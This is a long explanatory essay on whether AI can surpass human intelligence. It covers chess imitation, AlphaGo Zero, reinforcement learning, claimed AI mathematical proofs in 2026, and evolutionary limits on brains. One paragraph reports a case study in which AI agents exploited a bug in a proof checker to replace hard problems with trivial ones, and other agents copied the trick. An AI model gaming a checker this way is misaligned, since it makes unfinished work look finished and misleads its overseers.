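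The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. If the model gives move i a probability of pᵢ, then at temperature τ (tau) it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and 10 per cent choose each of six poor ones. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it finds it 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. In effect, the model at low temperatures plays the move that wins a vote among thousands of players, who each blunder sometimes but rarely all make the same blunder.

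The method fails when many players make the same mistake. If half the players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it every time. The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not clearly surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its training games. The experiment refutes the premise that an imitator can never beat its sources, but the gain comes from removing scattered errors, and a vote among weak players won't produce an opening that none of them has considered.

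A model trained on text pools the work of many people, so a "human level" ceiling set by everything people have written would be far above the ability of any individual. No person has read all of medicine, law and number theory, and a model that combined them would know far more than anyone alive, even if it knew only what people had written.

### Whether imitation can reach human level at all

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that no practical method of learning from data can produce human-like behaviour, which would put the limit well below human level. In their model, an engineer can collect examples of what people do in different situations, and has to find a program that matches human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argue that a fast method for doing this would also quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.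 The time required would therefore grow extremely fast as the situations became more complicated. Co-author Olivia Guest said in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* that even with perfect data, "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Some conceivable patterns of behaviour are practically impossible to learn, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. Similarly, nobody knows a fast method that solves every possible Sudoku grid of any size, but the ones in newspapers are easy. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of actual learning systems. Until someone repairs the proof, it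 doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Go provides the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from experience. The first AlphaGo trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. The program estimated that a human player would have chosen that move about one time in 10,000.

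AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Given a position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. At every turn, a search procedure used the network to look ahead along promising lines, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

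After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, an intermediate program, had started from human games and won 60 straight games against top professionals. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

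So human games were only a useful start. But self-play needs the exact results that the rules of Go supply. Mathematics and programming come closest to Go, since software can check a proof or run a program's tests. For a history of France or a new constitution, developers can ask people or another model to judge, but those judges assess the text without an exact result to check it against.

Even exact checkers can have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others quickly copied the trick, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers.

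### The shortage of human text

Developers need other sources of training data anyway, because the supply of human text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, which is only about ten times the size of a recent training set. They estimated that developers would use up this supply between 2026 and 2032.

A shortage of human text is a separate problem from the human-data ceiling. It could stop a model's progress even if text could teach superhuman skills, and finding more text would solve it. Training a model on its own unfiltered output is a poor substitute, because rare facts and phrasings disappear from one generation to the next. Genewein and colleagues think it more promising to use extra compute to improve a model's answers and then train the next model on them, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its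 own search. They expect the shortage to slow progress at most, if developers can produce such data as fast as they add compute. This is most plausible in subjects where software can check whether an answer has improved.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network already trained on much of the internet. This further training might teach the model something new, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

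An example shows how this can happen. If a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994$$

Reinforcement learning might raise that 2 per cent chance of success to 90 per cent. But by making the model favour a few successful approaches, it might also cut the chance of solving some other problem from 2 per cent to zero. The trained model would outperform the original when each gets one attempt, but do worse when each gets 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without expanding the range of problems they can solve.

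Several groups have disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning, and often will in hundreds of attempts. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on more varied tasks, and it solved some that the base model failed however often it tried. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then rewarded it for combining them in pairs. The model could then combine more than two. Fang Wu and colleagues, however, found that trained models usually lost more solvable problems than they gained. These findings seem to differ partly because the models trained for different lengths of time and on different tasks, so Yue's result is better evidence about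 the methods of early 2025 than about reinforcement learning in general.

The distinction also matters less than it seems for long tasks, because reinforcement learning can make a task feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵, so no feasible number of attempts would be enough. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each step to 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 37 per cent.

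### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled a great many questions that no mathematician had been able to settle, which they could not have done if human writing limited machines to what people already know. These systems had learned from human text and then by reinforcement learning, so the results test the two methods combined, not imitation alone.

Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which a small core program verifies each step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of this core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to confirm that the statement is the right one.

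The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found existing solutions that the maintainer of the problem list didn't know about. In January 2026 AI systems solved one of the lesser-known problems almost on their own, with a proof in Lean. Then in May an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

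The Jacobian conjecture said that a map made of polynomials is reversible if it has a constant Jacobian determinant, which means that it stretches areas by the same factor everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has this property, and (u − v², v) undoes it. An AI model disproved the conjecture after 87 years, according to the blog Noahpinion, and the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to help him understand the solution. Checking a counterexample is far easier than finding one. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that, for instance, the map sends two different points to the same place.

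The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. OpenAI says its agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct. The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" as it began a slow review.

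A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI's models may have produced two different proofs. In OpenAI's solution, an outside force also pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a proof of breakdown without such a force. They have not released a numerical data file that the proof needs, so nobody else can fully check it yet, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

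Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year and kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on their work. If its model had learned from those drafts, the September proof would be weaker evidence that a machine can go beyond what people know. OpenAI says an internal investigation ruled this out.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes each as solving a well-known and important open problem. Others count 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that gives 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Many of the manuscripts have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had less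 than two months to read them.

Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean code states the right problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

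### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis implies that the errors in standard estimates of how many primes lie below a given number are as small as they can be. For example, a standard formula estimates about 78,627 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

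The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that several independent checkers accepted the proof, although some repeat checks were still running on 22 November. The Clay institute won't consider a prize until at least two years after a qualifying publication.

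*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes working with Claude on the proof. He proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't yet understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more compute. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a leading expert and a machine can do together than of what the machine can do alone.

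### New concepts or old ones

The human-data ceiling is false in its plainest sense, because systems that began by learning from human writing have established facts that no person knew. This leaves open only a narrower version of the claim, close to the abstraction barrier, that such systems can recombine human concepts but not add to them.

Most of the 2026 results that mathematicians have been able to study fit the narrower claim. The unit distance proof applied established tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane. Navier-Stokes was the Millennium problem that experts expected to be solved next, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were using an approach similar to OpenAI's. One of the October manuscripts proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that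 it "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with". The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. Genewein and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that AI in general is superhuman only in speed and memory. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is only a list of polynomials, so the ideas that led to it could be old or new.

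The Riemann proof is the most likely exception. In March Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the October one. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settled a simpler related problem. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique. Datta reports that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, which should make it easier to tell.

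Even a new concept in the Riemann proof would not fully test the abstraction barrier, which concerns concepts that people drew from observation, such as force. Mathematicians can deduce a theorem from axioms already in print. Still, the results show that recombining known ideas goes much further than many experts expected. Tao, for example, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

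The mass gap, the unsolved half of the Yang-Mills problem, may be a better test within mathematics. It requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks an AI would have no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

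## Whether evolution has already produced the most intelligent minds possible

The proofs of 2026 show that machines can find truths people had missed. They don't show that a mind much more intelligent than ours is possible, because a reasoner that was merely faster and more patient might have found them too. The peak-intelligence argument says that no such mind is possible, and its evidence comes from evolution. It has four premises:

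1. Among our ancestors, more intelligent individuals had more surviving offspring.
2. Natural selection had enough time and enough genetic variation to find the available improvements.
3. People are therefore close to the best that brains can be.
4. What brains cannot exceed, machines cannot exceed either.

Evolution would have produced the most intelligent minds possible only if more intelligence led to more offspring at every level of intelligence, not just at the levels our ancestors passed through. If the drawbacks of extra intelligence began to outweigh its benefits at some point, evolution would have stopped increasing it there. People would then have the most useful amount of intelligence for a hunter-gatherer, which could be far below the greatest amount possible.

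### What extra intelligence costs

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so for most of that time the benefits of extra intelligence probably outweighed its serious drawbacks. The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*). Walking upright keeps the birth canal narrow, which limits the size of a baby's head. More of the brain's growth could happen after birth, but a longer childhood was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

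The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig described another kind of cost in 2011. They asked why people aren't smarter already, given that small chemical changes in the brain seem able to improve memory or attention. Their answer is that more of a mental trait is often worse. Persistence is a good example. Suppose a forager who spends t minutes at a bush picks a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and the next bush is five minutes' walk away. The forager's harvest, in bushes per minute, is

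$$\frac{1-e^{-0.6t}}{t+5}$$

This is highest, at 0.104, for a forager who leaves after about 2.9 minutes. It falls to 0.075 if the forager leaves after one minute and to 0.067 if it stays for ten. Hills and Hertwig apply the same curve to how long a person should concentrate on any goal before switching to another. A drug that made everyone more persistent would help people who give up too soon and harm people who already stop at the right time. In one experiment they cite, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs.

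Improving one ability can also damage another. Hills and Hertwig give the example of Shereshevskii, a man with an apparently limitless memory who had trouble remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. If evolution has already found the best balance between two abilities, the loss in one will outweigh any further gain in the other.

But a mind that strikes the best balance could still be improved. A forager who picked berries twice as fast would still have a best time to leave, after about 1.9 minutes, but would collect 0.130 bushes' worth of berries per minute, a quarter more than before. Hills and Hertwig themselves say that trade-offs don't make the human mind optimal or rule out improving it.

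The benefits of intelligence also spread to less intelligent people. If one hunter invents a better trap, the neighbours can copy it without feeding a larger brain. The whole band eats better, but the inventor's children gain little advantage over the neighbours' children, and natural selection depends on that advantage. So a level of intelligence that would be best for the group can put the individual at a disadvantage.

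James Miles argues in Philosophy Now that the need for stable groups limits intelligence in every species without language, because smarter primates are better at cheating and so can cooperate only in small groups. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees and bonobos rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Language and shared ideas let people form much larger groups. Miles thinks culture holds these groups together in place of biology, so he expects no further selection for intelligence.

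Group size is weak support for this. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found the opposite trend among primates, where species with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups. Selection also doesn't necessarily stop when culture starts. It continues as long as people with some genes have more surviving children than people with others, whatever holds their society together.

Even if Miles were right, he would only have explained why natural selection stopped raising intelligence. That explanation would weaken the peak-intelligence argument, because brains would have stopped improving due to food, birth or cheating, not because no better mind was possible.

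### How natural selection finds improvements

Given enough time, selection can bring some traits close to their physical limits. Rod cells in the human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But vision is hundreds of millions of years old, while writing is only about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations. Bostrom and colleagues point out that there has been little specific selection for literacy or mathematics. Evolution's success with eyes is therefore a poor guide to how close people are to the best possible mathematician.

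Selection is also limited to spreading genetic changes that already help, and it tends to remove harmful ones even if they would be useful later in combination with others. Suppose two mutations each slightly damage the brain but together greatly improve it. If one person in 100,000 carries each mutation, only one in ten billion carries both, and each of that person's children would have only about a one-in-four chance of inheriting the pair. An engineer who knew about the combination could make both changes at once.

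In biology, a local optimum is a design that no small change can improve. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the appendix may be one. It can become fatally infected, so our ancestors might have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection may be unable to remove it by gradually shrinking it. Mammal brains may also be a local optimum. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain, on average, about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Mammals inherited a different kind of brain and can't switch to the bird design, even if it would be better.

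Useful mutations also take a long time to spread. Suppose a variant gives its carriers 0.1 per cent more surviving offspring, and that it starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The ratio of the variant to its alternative grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation, so the number of generations it needs to reach half the population is

$$\frac{\ln 9{,}999}{\ln 1.001} \approx 9{,}200$$

That is about 250,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed. A new mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent also has only about a 1 in 500 chance of surviving, because its first few carriers may have no children for reasons unrelated to the mutation.

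Evolution also depends on the supply of mutations, which was small for most of human history because populations were small. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, notes that the population had grown more than a hundredfold by the time of cities and farming villages, which gave useful mutations about a hundred times as many chances to arise. In 2007 he and his colleagues estimated that selection over the last 40,000 years had been about ten times as fast as the long-term rate, partly because of the extra mutations and partly because people were living in new ways. If a larger population speeds up evolution, earlier and smaller populations had probably not acquired every available improvement.

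### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA can test more directly whether evolution had stopped changing the human mind. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether its frequency had shifted in a consistent direction over time, after allowing for migration and mixing between populations. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, many of them connected with immunity.

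Intelligence is harder to study because thousands of variants each affect it slightly. The researchers used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores for household income and years of schooling also rose. Nearly all the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. David Reich, who led the research, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that selection on the intelligence score was strongest in the Bronze Age, between about 5,000 and 2,000 years ago. This counts against Miles's view, since people had language and culture long before then.

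A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the genetic score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence, because the score accounts for only part of the variation in test results. If it accounts for 5 per cent of the variation among people today, its correlation with the results is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The rise would then predict an improvement of about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many of the relevant variants, but there are no test results from Bronze Age farmers to check this against.

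The score might also reflect environmental differences rather than genetic ones, as The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains. If northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans because of their environment, careless researchers will conclude that any variant more common in the north makes people tall. Their score will show a genetic difference in height that doesn't exist.

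When Akbari and colleagues ignored population structure, their data appeared to show overwhelming evidence of selection on height, but the evidence disappeared when they corrected for it. For years of schooling, they repeated the analysis with genetic associations measured in East Asia, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and again found selection. Associations measured within families, which population structure does not bias, also pointed towards selection, but the evidence was much weaker because the family studies were small.

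These checks make it likely that selection acted on some trait, but that trait may not have been intelligence. The variants that raise the schooling score also tend to accompany lower body fat, faster walking and having a first child later. Reich speculates that the underlying trait could be a tendency to plan ahead or put off rewards. Hawks adds that scores built from living people may not apply to ancient populations, where neighbouring variants occurred together in different combinations. He also warns that the method assumes constant selection, so it probably misses cases in which selection changed direction.

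Selection does change direction. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent, perhaps because the disease had become common. In Iceland, selection has lowered the genetic score for years of schooling over the last century, reversing the earlier trend. Because conditions kept changing, people may never have been fully adapted to them.

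Ancient DNA is therefore moderate evidence that selection had not finished. A defender of the peak-intelligence argument could reply that hunter-gatherers had reached their best level, and farming then changed what the best level was. But then the best level depends on how people live, so it is unlikely to be a limit on all possible minds.

### How much higher existing variants could take people

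Even without new mutations, human brains could be better than they are. Twin and family studies consistently find that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the variation in test scores. If selection had given everyone the best combination of genes, no such differences would remain.

The physicist Stephen Hsu has tried to estimate how much room this leaves for greater intelligence. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he estimates that roughly 10,000 genetic variants affect a trait such as intelligence. He argues that their effects are mostly additive, meaning that each variant adds or subtracts about the same amount regardless of the person's other variants.

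To see what follows, suppose there are exactly 10,000 variants with equal effects, and that each has a helpful version and a harmful one, which are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies of each, or 20,000 in total, and an average person has 10,000 helpful ones. By the usual formula for coin flips, the standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71. The best possible combination has 10,000 more helpful copies than average, so in standard deviations it lies

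$$\frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000/2}} = \sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 141$$

above the mean. Nobody gets anywhere near this by chance. Among all the people alive today, the luckiest would be only about six standard deviations above average.

The answer depends heavily on how common the harmful variants are. In an example in Hsu's paper, an average person has about 1,000 of them, and someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence has about 900. At that rate, removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by about 30 standard deviations.

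Neither figure is a believable forecast, because additivity has been observed in ordinary people, not in people so far outside the normal range. Height, for example, also depends on thousands of variants with mostly additive effects, and its genetic standard deviation is about 6 centimetres. An increase of 141 standard deviations would produce a person about ten metres tall, whose bones would break under the weight.

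A very small departure from additivity would be enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose a person whose variants add up to x standard deviations is actually at x − 0.01x². At x = 3 the difference is only 0.09, which researchers could easily miss. But the actual value peaks at 25 standard deviations, when x is 50, and then falls. The supposedly perfect combination, at x = 141, would be 58 standard deviations below average.

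Animal breeding suggests that large gains are possible but have drawbacks. When researchers raised different strains of chicken on the same feed, a commercial strain from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a strain from 1957. Modern meat chickens often have leg and heart problems. Breeders had bred the birds far beyond their original range of weights, but such birds could survive only in farmers' care.

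Hsu's argument therefore securely supports only modest conclusions. Exceptionally able people have normal human brains, so the average person is well below the best that such brains can do. Better combinations of existing genetic variants could probably produce people beyond today's range, although nobody knows how far beyond. But this variation doesn't show that selection was still raising intelligence, because it would persist even if intelligence had stopped rising long ago. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and selection takes time to remove them. In a small population, it can't reliably remove those with tiny effects.

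### Brain size and the Neanderthals

The best evidence that brains reached a limit is the fossil record, which shows that human brains stopped getting much bigger after millions of years of growth. Skulls about 300,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco already held brains of modern size. Some researchers think brains have shrunk since then. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the decline came in the last 3,000 years, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such decline.

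Neanderthal brains averaged roughly 1,450 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, slightly more than the average of about 1,350 in people today. Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago while our species spread across the world, so the larger brains that evolution had produced apparently gave them no decisive advantage.

Whales seem to support the same conclusion. A blue whale weighs about 100 tonnes, and its brain makes up less than 0.01 per cent of that. It could support a brain several times larger with little extra food, and a newborn calf, which is about as heavy as a hippopotamus, has plenty of room for one. If adding neurons were enough to produce greater intelligence, we might expect some whale to have it.

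This is suggestive, but brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. Among people today, the correlation between brain size and cognitive test scores is about 0.4 according to Bostrom and colleagues, and some later studies put it nearer 0.2. Neanderthals had heavier bodies than we do and lived in small, scattered groups, so their disappearance may have had little to do with their intelligence. Most of an elephant's 257 billion neurons are outside the cortex, which has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex.

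Human brains also kept evolving after they stopped getting larger. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the rounded shape of the modern human brain developed gradually and reached its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on genetic variants linked to brain volume during the period in which the intelligence score was rising. Both findings suggest that how a brain works can change while its size stays the same.

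The whale's brain also had to be useful to an animal without hands, which can't make tools or keep records and so may gain little from understanding more about the world. In each of these cases, extra brain tissue may have stopped being worth having well before it stopped making the animal more intelligent. Some of the obstacles may be physical, such as the energy neurons use and the time signals take to cross a large brain, but applying those to machines would also require separate evidence.

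### The minimum needed for a civilisation

People are unlikely to be close to the maximum possible intelligence, because they were the first species to build a civilisation. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* sets out the reasoning. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from small rat-like animals to chimpanzees, and about 5 million more to get to people. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence rose slowly, the first species to start a civilisation would have been just intelligent enough to do so. Culture would then have changed far faster than genes, so members of that species would be asking how intelligent they were before they had evolved to be much more intelligent. People should therefore expect to be near the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation, and there is no reason for that minimum to be close to the maximum.

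People are plausibly close to the minimum intelligence needed for farming. If intelligence rose at a steady pace over 5 million years, the last 12,000 years would account for only about 0.24 per cent of the difference between chimpanzees and people. But people may have been capable of farming much earlier. Farming began independently in several places after the last ice age, which suggests that people had long been capable of it but lacked a suitable climate. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and at the same steady pace, that much time would have added 6 per cent of the difference. People could therefore be somewhat above the minimum, but still close to it on this scale.

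A better objection is that being the first to build a civilisation doesn't show that people had room left to evolve. Suppose that evolution on many planets produces a thousand lineages of clever animals, each with a limit on intelligence set by its body and way of life. Ten have limits high enough for a civilisation, and nine of those have limits only just above that level. Most civilisations would then belong to species near both the minimum intelligence needed and their own maximum.

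In this example, however, the tenth lineage can go much further. The other nine are near the limit for their kind of animal, not for brains in general. To conclude that people are close to the best that brains can be, one would need a reason to think every lineage has about the same limit. The fossils aren't evidence for a shared limit, and the differences between worms, chimpanzees and people make one unlikely.

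### From brains to machines

Even if human brains were the best possible brains, the peak-intelligence argument would still need evidence that machines can't do better. Engineers often build things that exceed what any animal can do. The heaviest living birds that can fly weigh about 20 kilograms, while a large airliner can take off at more than 500 tonnes. Cars and trains run on wheels, which no large animal has.

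In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg explained why evolved designs can leave room for improvement. They were writing about changes to people, and they updated the analysis in a 2021 paper with Matthew van der Merwe. They begin by asking why, if a change would be beneficial, evolution hasn't already made it, and they give three kinds of answer, all of which apply even more strongly to machines.

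The constraints that limited the human brain may have loosened. The brain evolved in people who were often short of food, and most people in rich countries now have more than enough. Caesarean sections also allow babies with larger heads to be born safely. A data centre is even less constrained, since it can draw as much power as a city and its size isn't limited by childbirth.

Engineers may also want something different from what evolution favoured. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave more descendants, so we wouldn't expect it to produce a contraceptive, which people find useful because it prevents pregnancy. There was also little selection pressure for a brain that could prove theorems about prime numbers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone might accept a worse sense of smell in exchange for greater skill with abstract symbols, and a machine built for mathematics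 doesn't need a sense of smell at all.

Finally, evolution can't take some steps. No animal could grow a titanium skeleton or a fast silicon chip, however useful. Bostrom and colleagues sensibly add that such a limit fully explains a missing ability only if evolution also couldn't have produced the same benefit by another route. A biological brain could perhaps have evolved a much better memory without silicon, for example, so the absence of silicon doesn't fully explain why people forget things. But a machine's builders don't need to explain why people forget. If a better memory would have required more food or attention than our ancestors could spare, a machine can still have one, provided that its builders can supply the resources it needs.

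Logic or the limits of available information may well hold back every possible mind, and a defender could say this makes intelligence different from flight. But evolution's history isn't good evidence for where those limits are. The food that larger brains need and the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads would have stopped brains from growing whether the ultimate limit was just above human intelligence or a thousand times higher. Showing that the limit is close would require direct evidence, for example that people already make nearly perfect use of the information they have.

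Surpassing the brain may still be hard. Bostrom and colleagues warn that evolution often used primitive means to achieve what engineers still can't do with the best technology. If engineers failed for decades to build a machine that learns as well as a child, that would show that evolution is hard to beat, but not that it had produced the most intelligent minds possible.

### What the argument says about enhancing people

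The argument's most clearly false premise is that machines share the limits of brains, and its conclusion about machines depends on that premise. Human brains are probably not close to the best possible brains either, though the evidence for this is less direct. It is much more reasonable to believe that the human brain is good given the conditions under which it evolved, and this has consequences for anyone who wants to improve it.

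According to the Algernon principle, any simple change that would make people much more intelligent should have reduced survival or reproduction in some way, because otherwise evolution would probably have produced it already. The principle is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes first the mouse and then a man brilliant, before both decline. A pill that slightly alters the level of one brain chemical, for example, makes the sort of change that mutations must have produced many times.

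In 1999, researchers led by Joe Tsien gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, which helps strengthen connections between neurons. The mice learned faster and remembered better than normal mice. Two years later, another experiment found that mice with the same change were more sensitive to lasting pain. The better memory might be worth the extra pain in a laboratory cage, but that sensitivity could be a serious disadvantage in the wild.

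The principle allows for enhancement in some cases, for the reasons Bostrom and Sandberg give. An enhancement is more promising if someone can identify the drawback that kept evolution from producing it and show that this drawback no longer matters. A drug that made the brain use more energy would pass this test if its only drawback were that people had to eat more. A drug that reduced the need for sleep is more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

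Removing rare harmful mutations should also be safer than most changes, since many of them are recent errors that selection hasn't had time to remove. Common variants with large benefits deserve more suspicion. If one raised intelligence without drawbacks, it should have spread to almost everyone long ago, unless it is new or its drawbacks have only recently disappeared.

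## The physical limits of brains and which of them bind machines

Physics would have limited our ancestors' brains even if food had been unlimited and babies with much larger heads had been easy to deliver. The science journalist Douglas Fox made this case in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), where he asked whether neurons themselves, and not just the human body, put a ceiling on intelligence. If they do, that ceiling applies to machines only where the same physics governs silicon chips.

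A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a thin fibre, the axon, to synapses, its contact points with other neurons. A brain could evolve to be more powerful by adding neurons, shrinking them so that more fit in the same skull, or making them send more pulses a second. Fox reports research suggesting that all of these changes soon bring severe drawbacks.

### Longer wires are slower

More neurons take up more room, so signals have to travel farther. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

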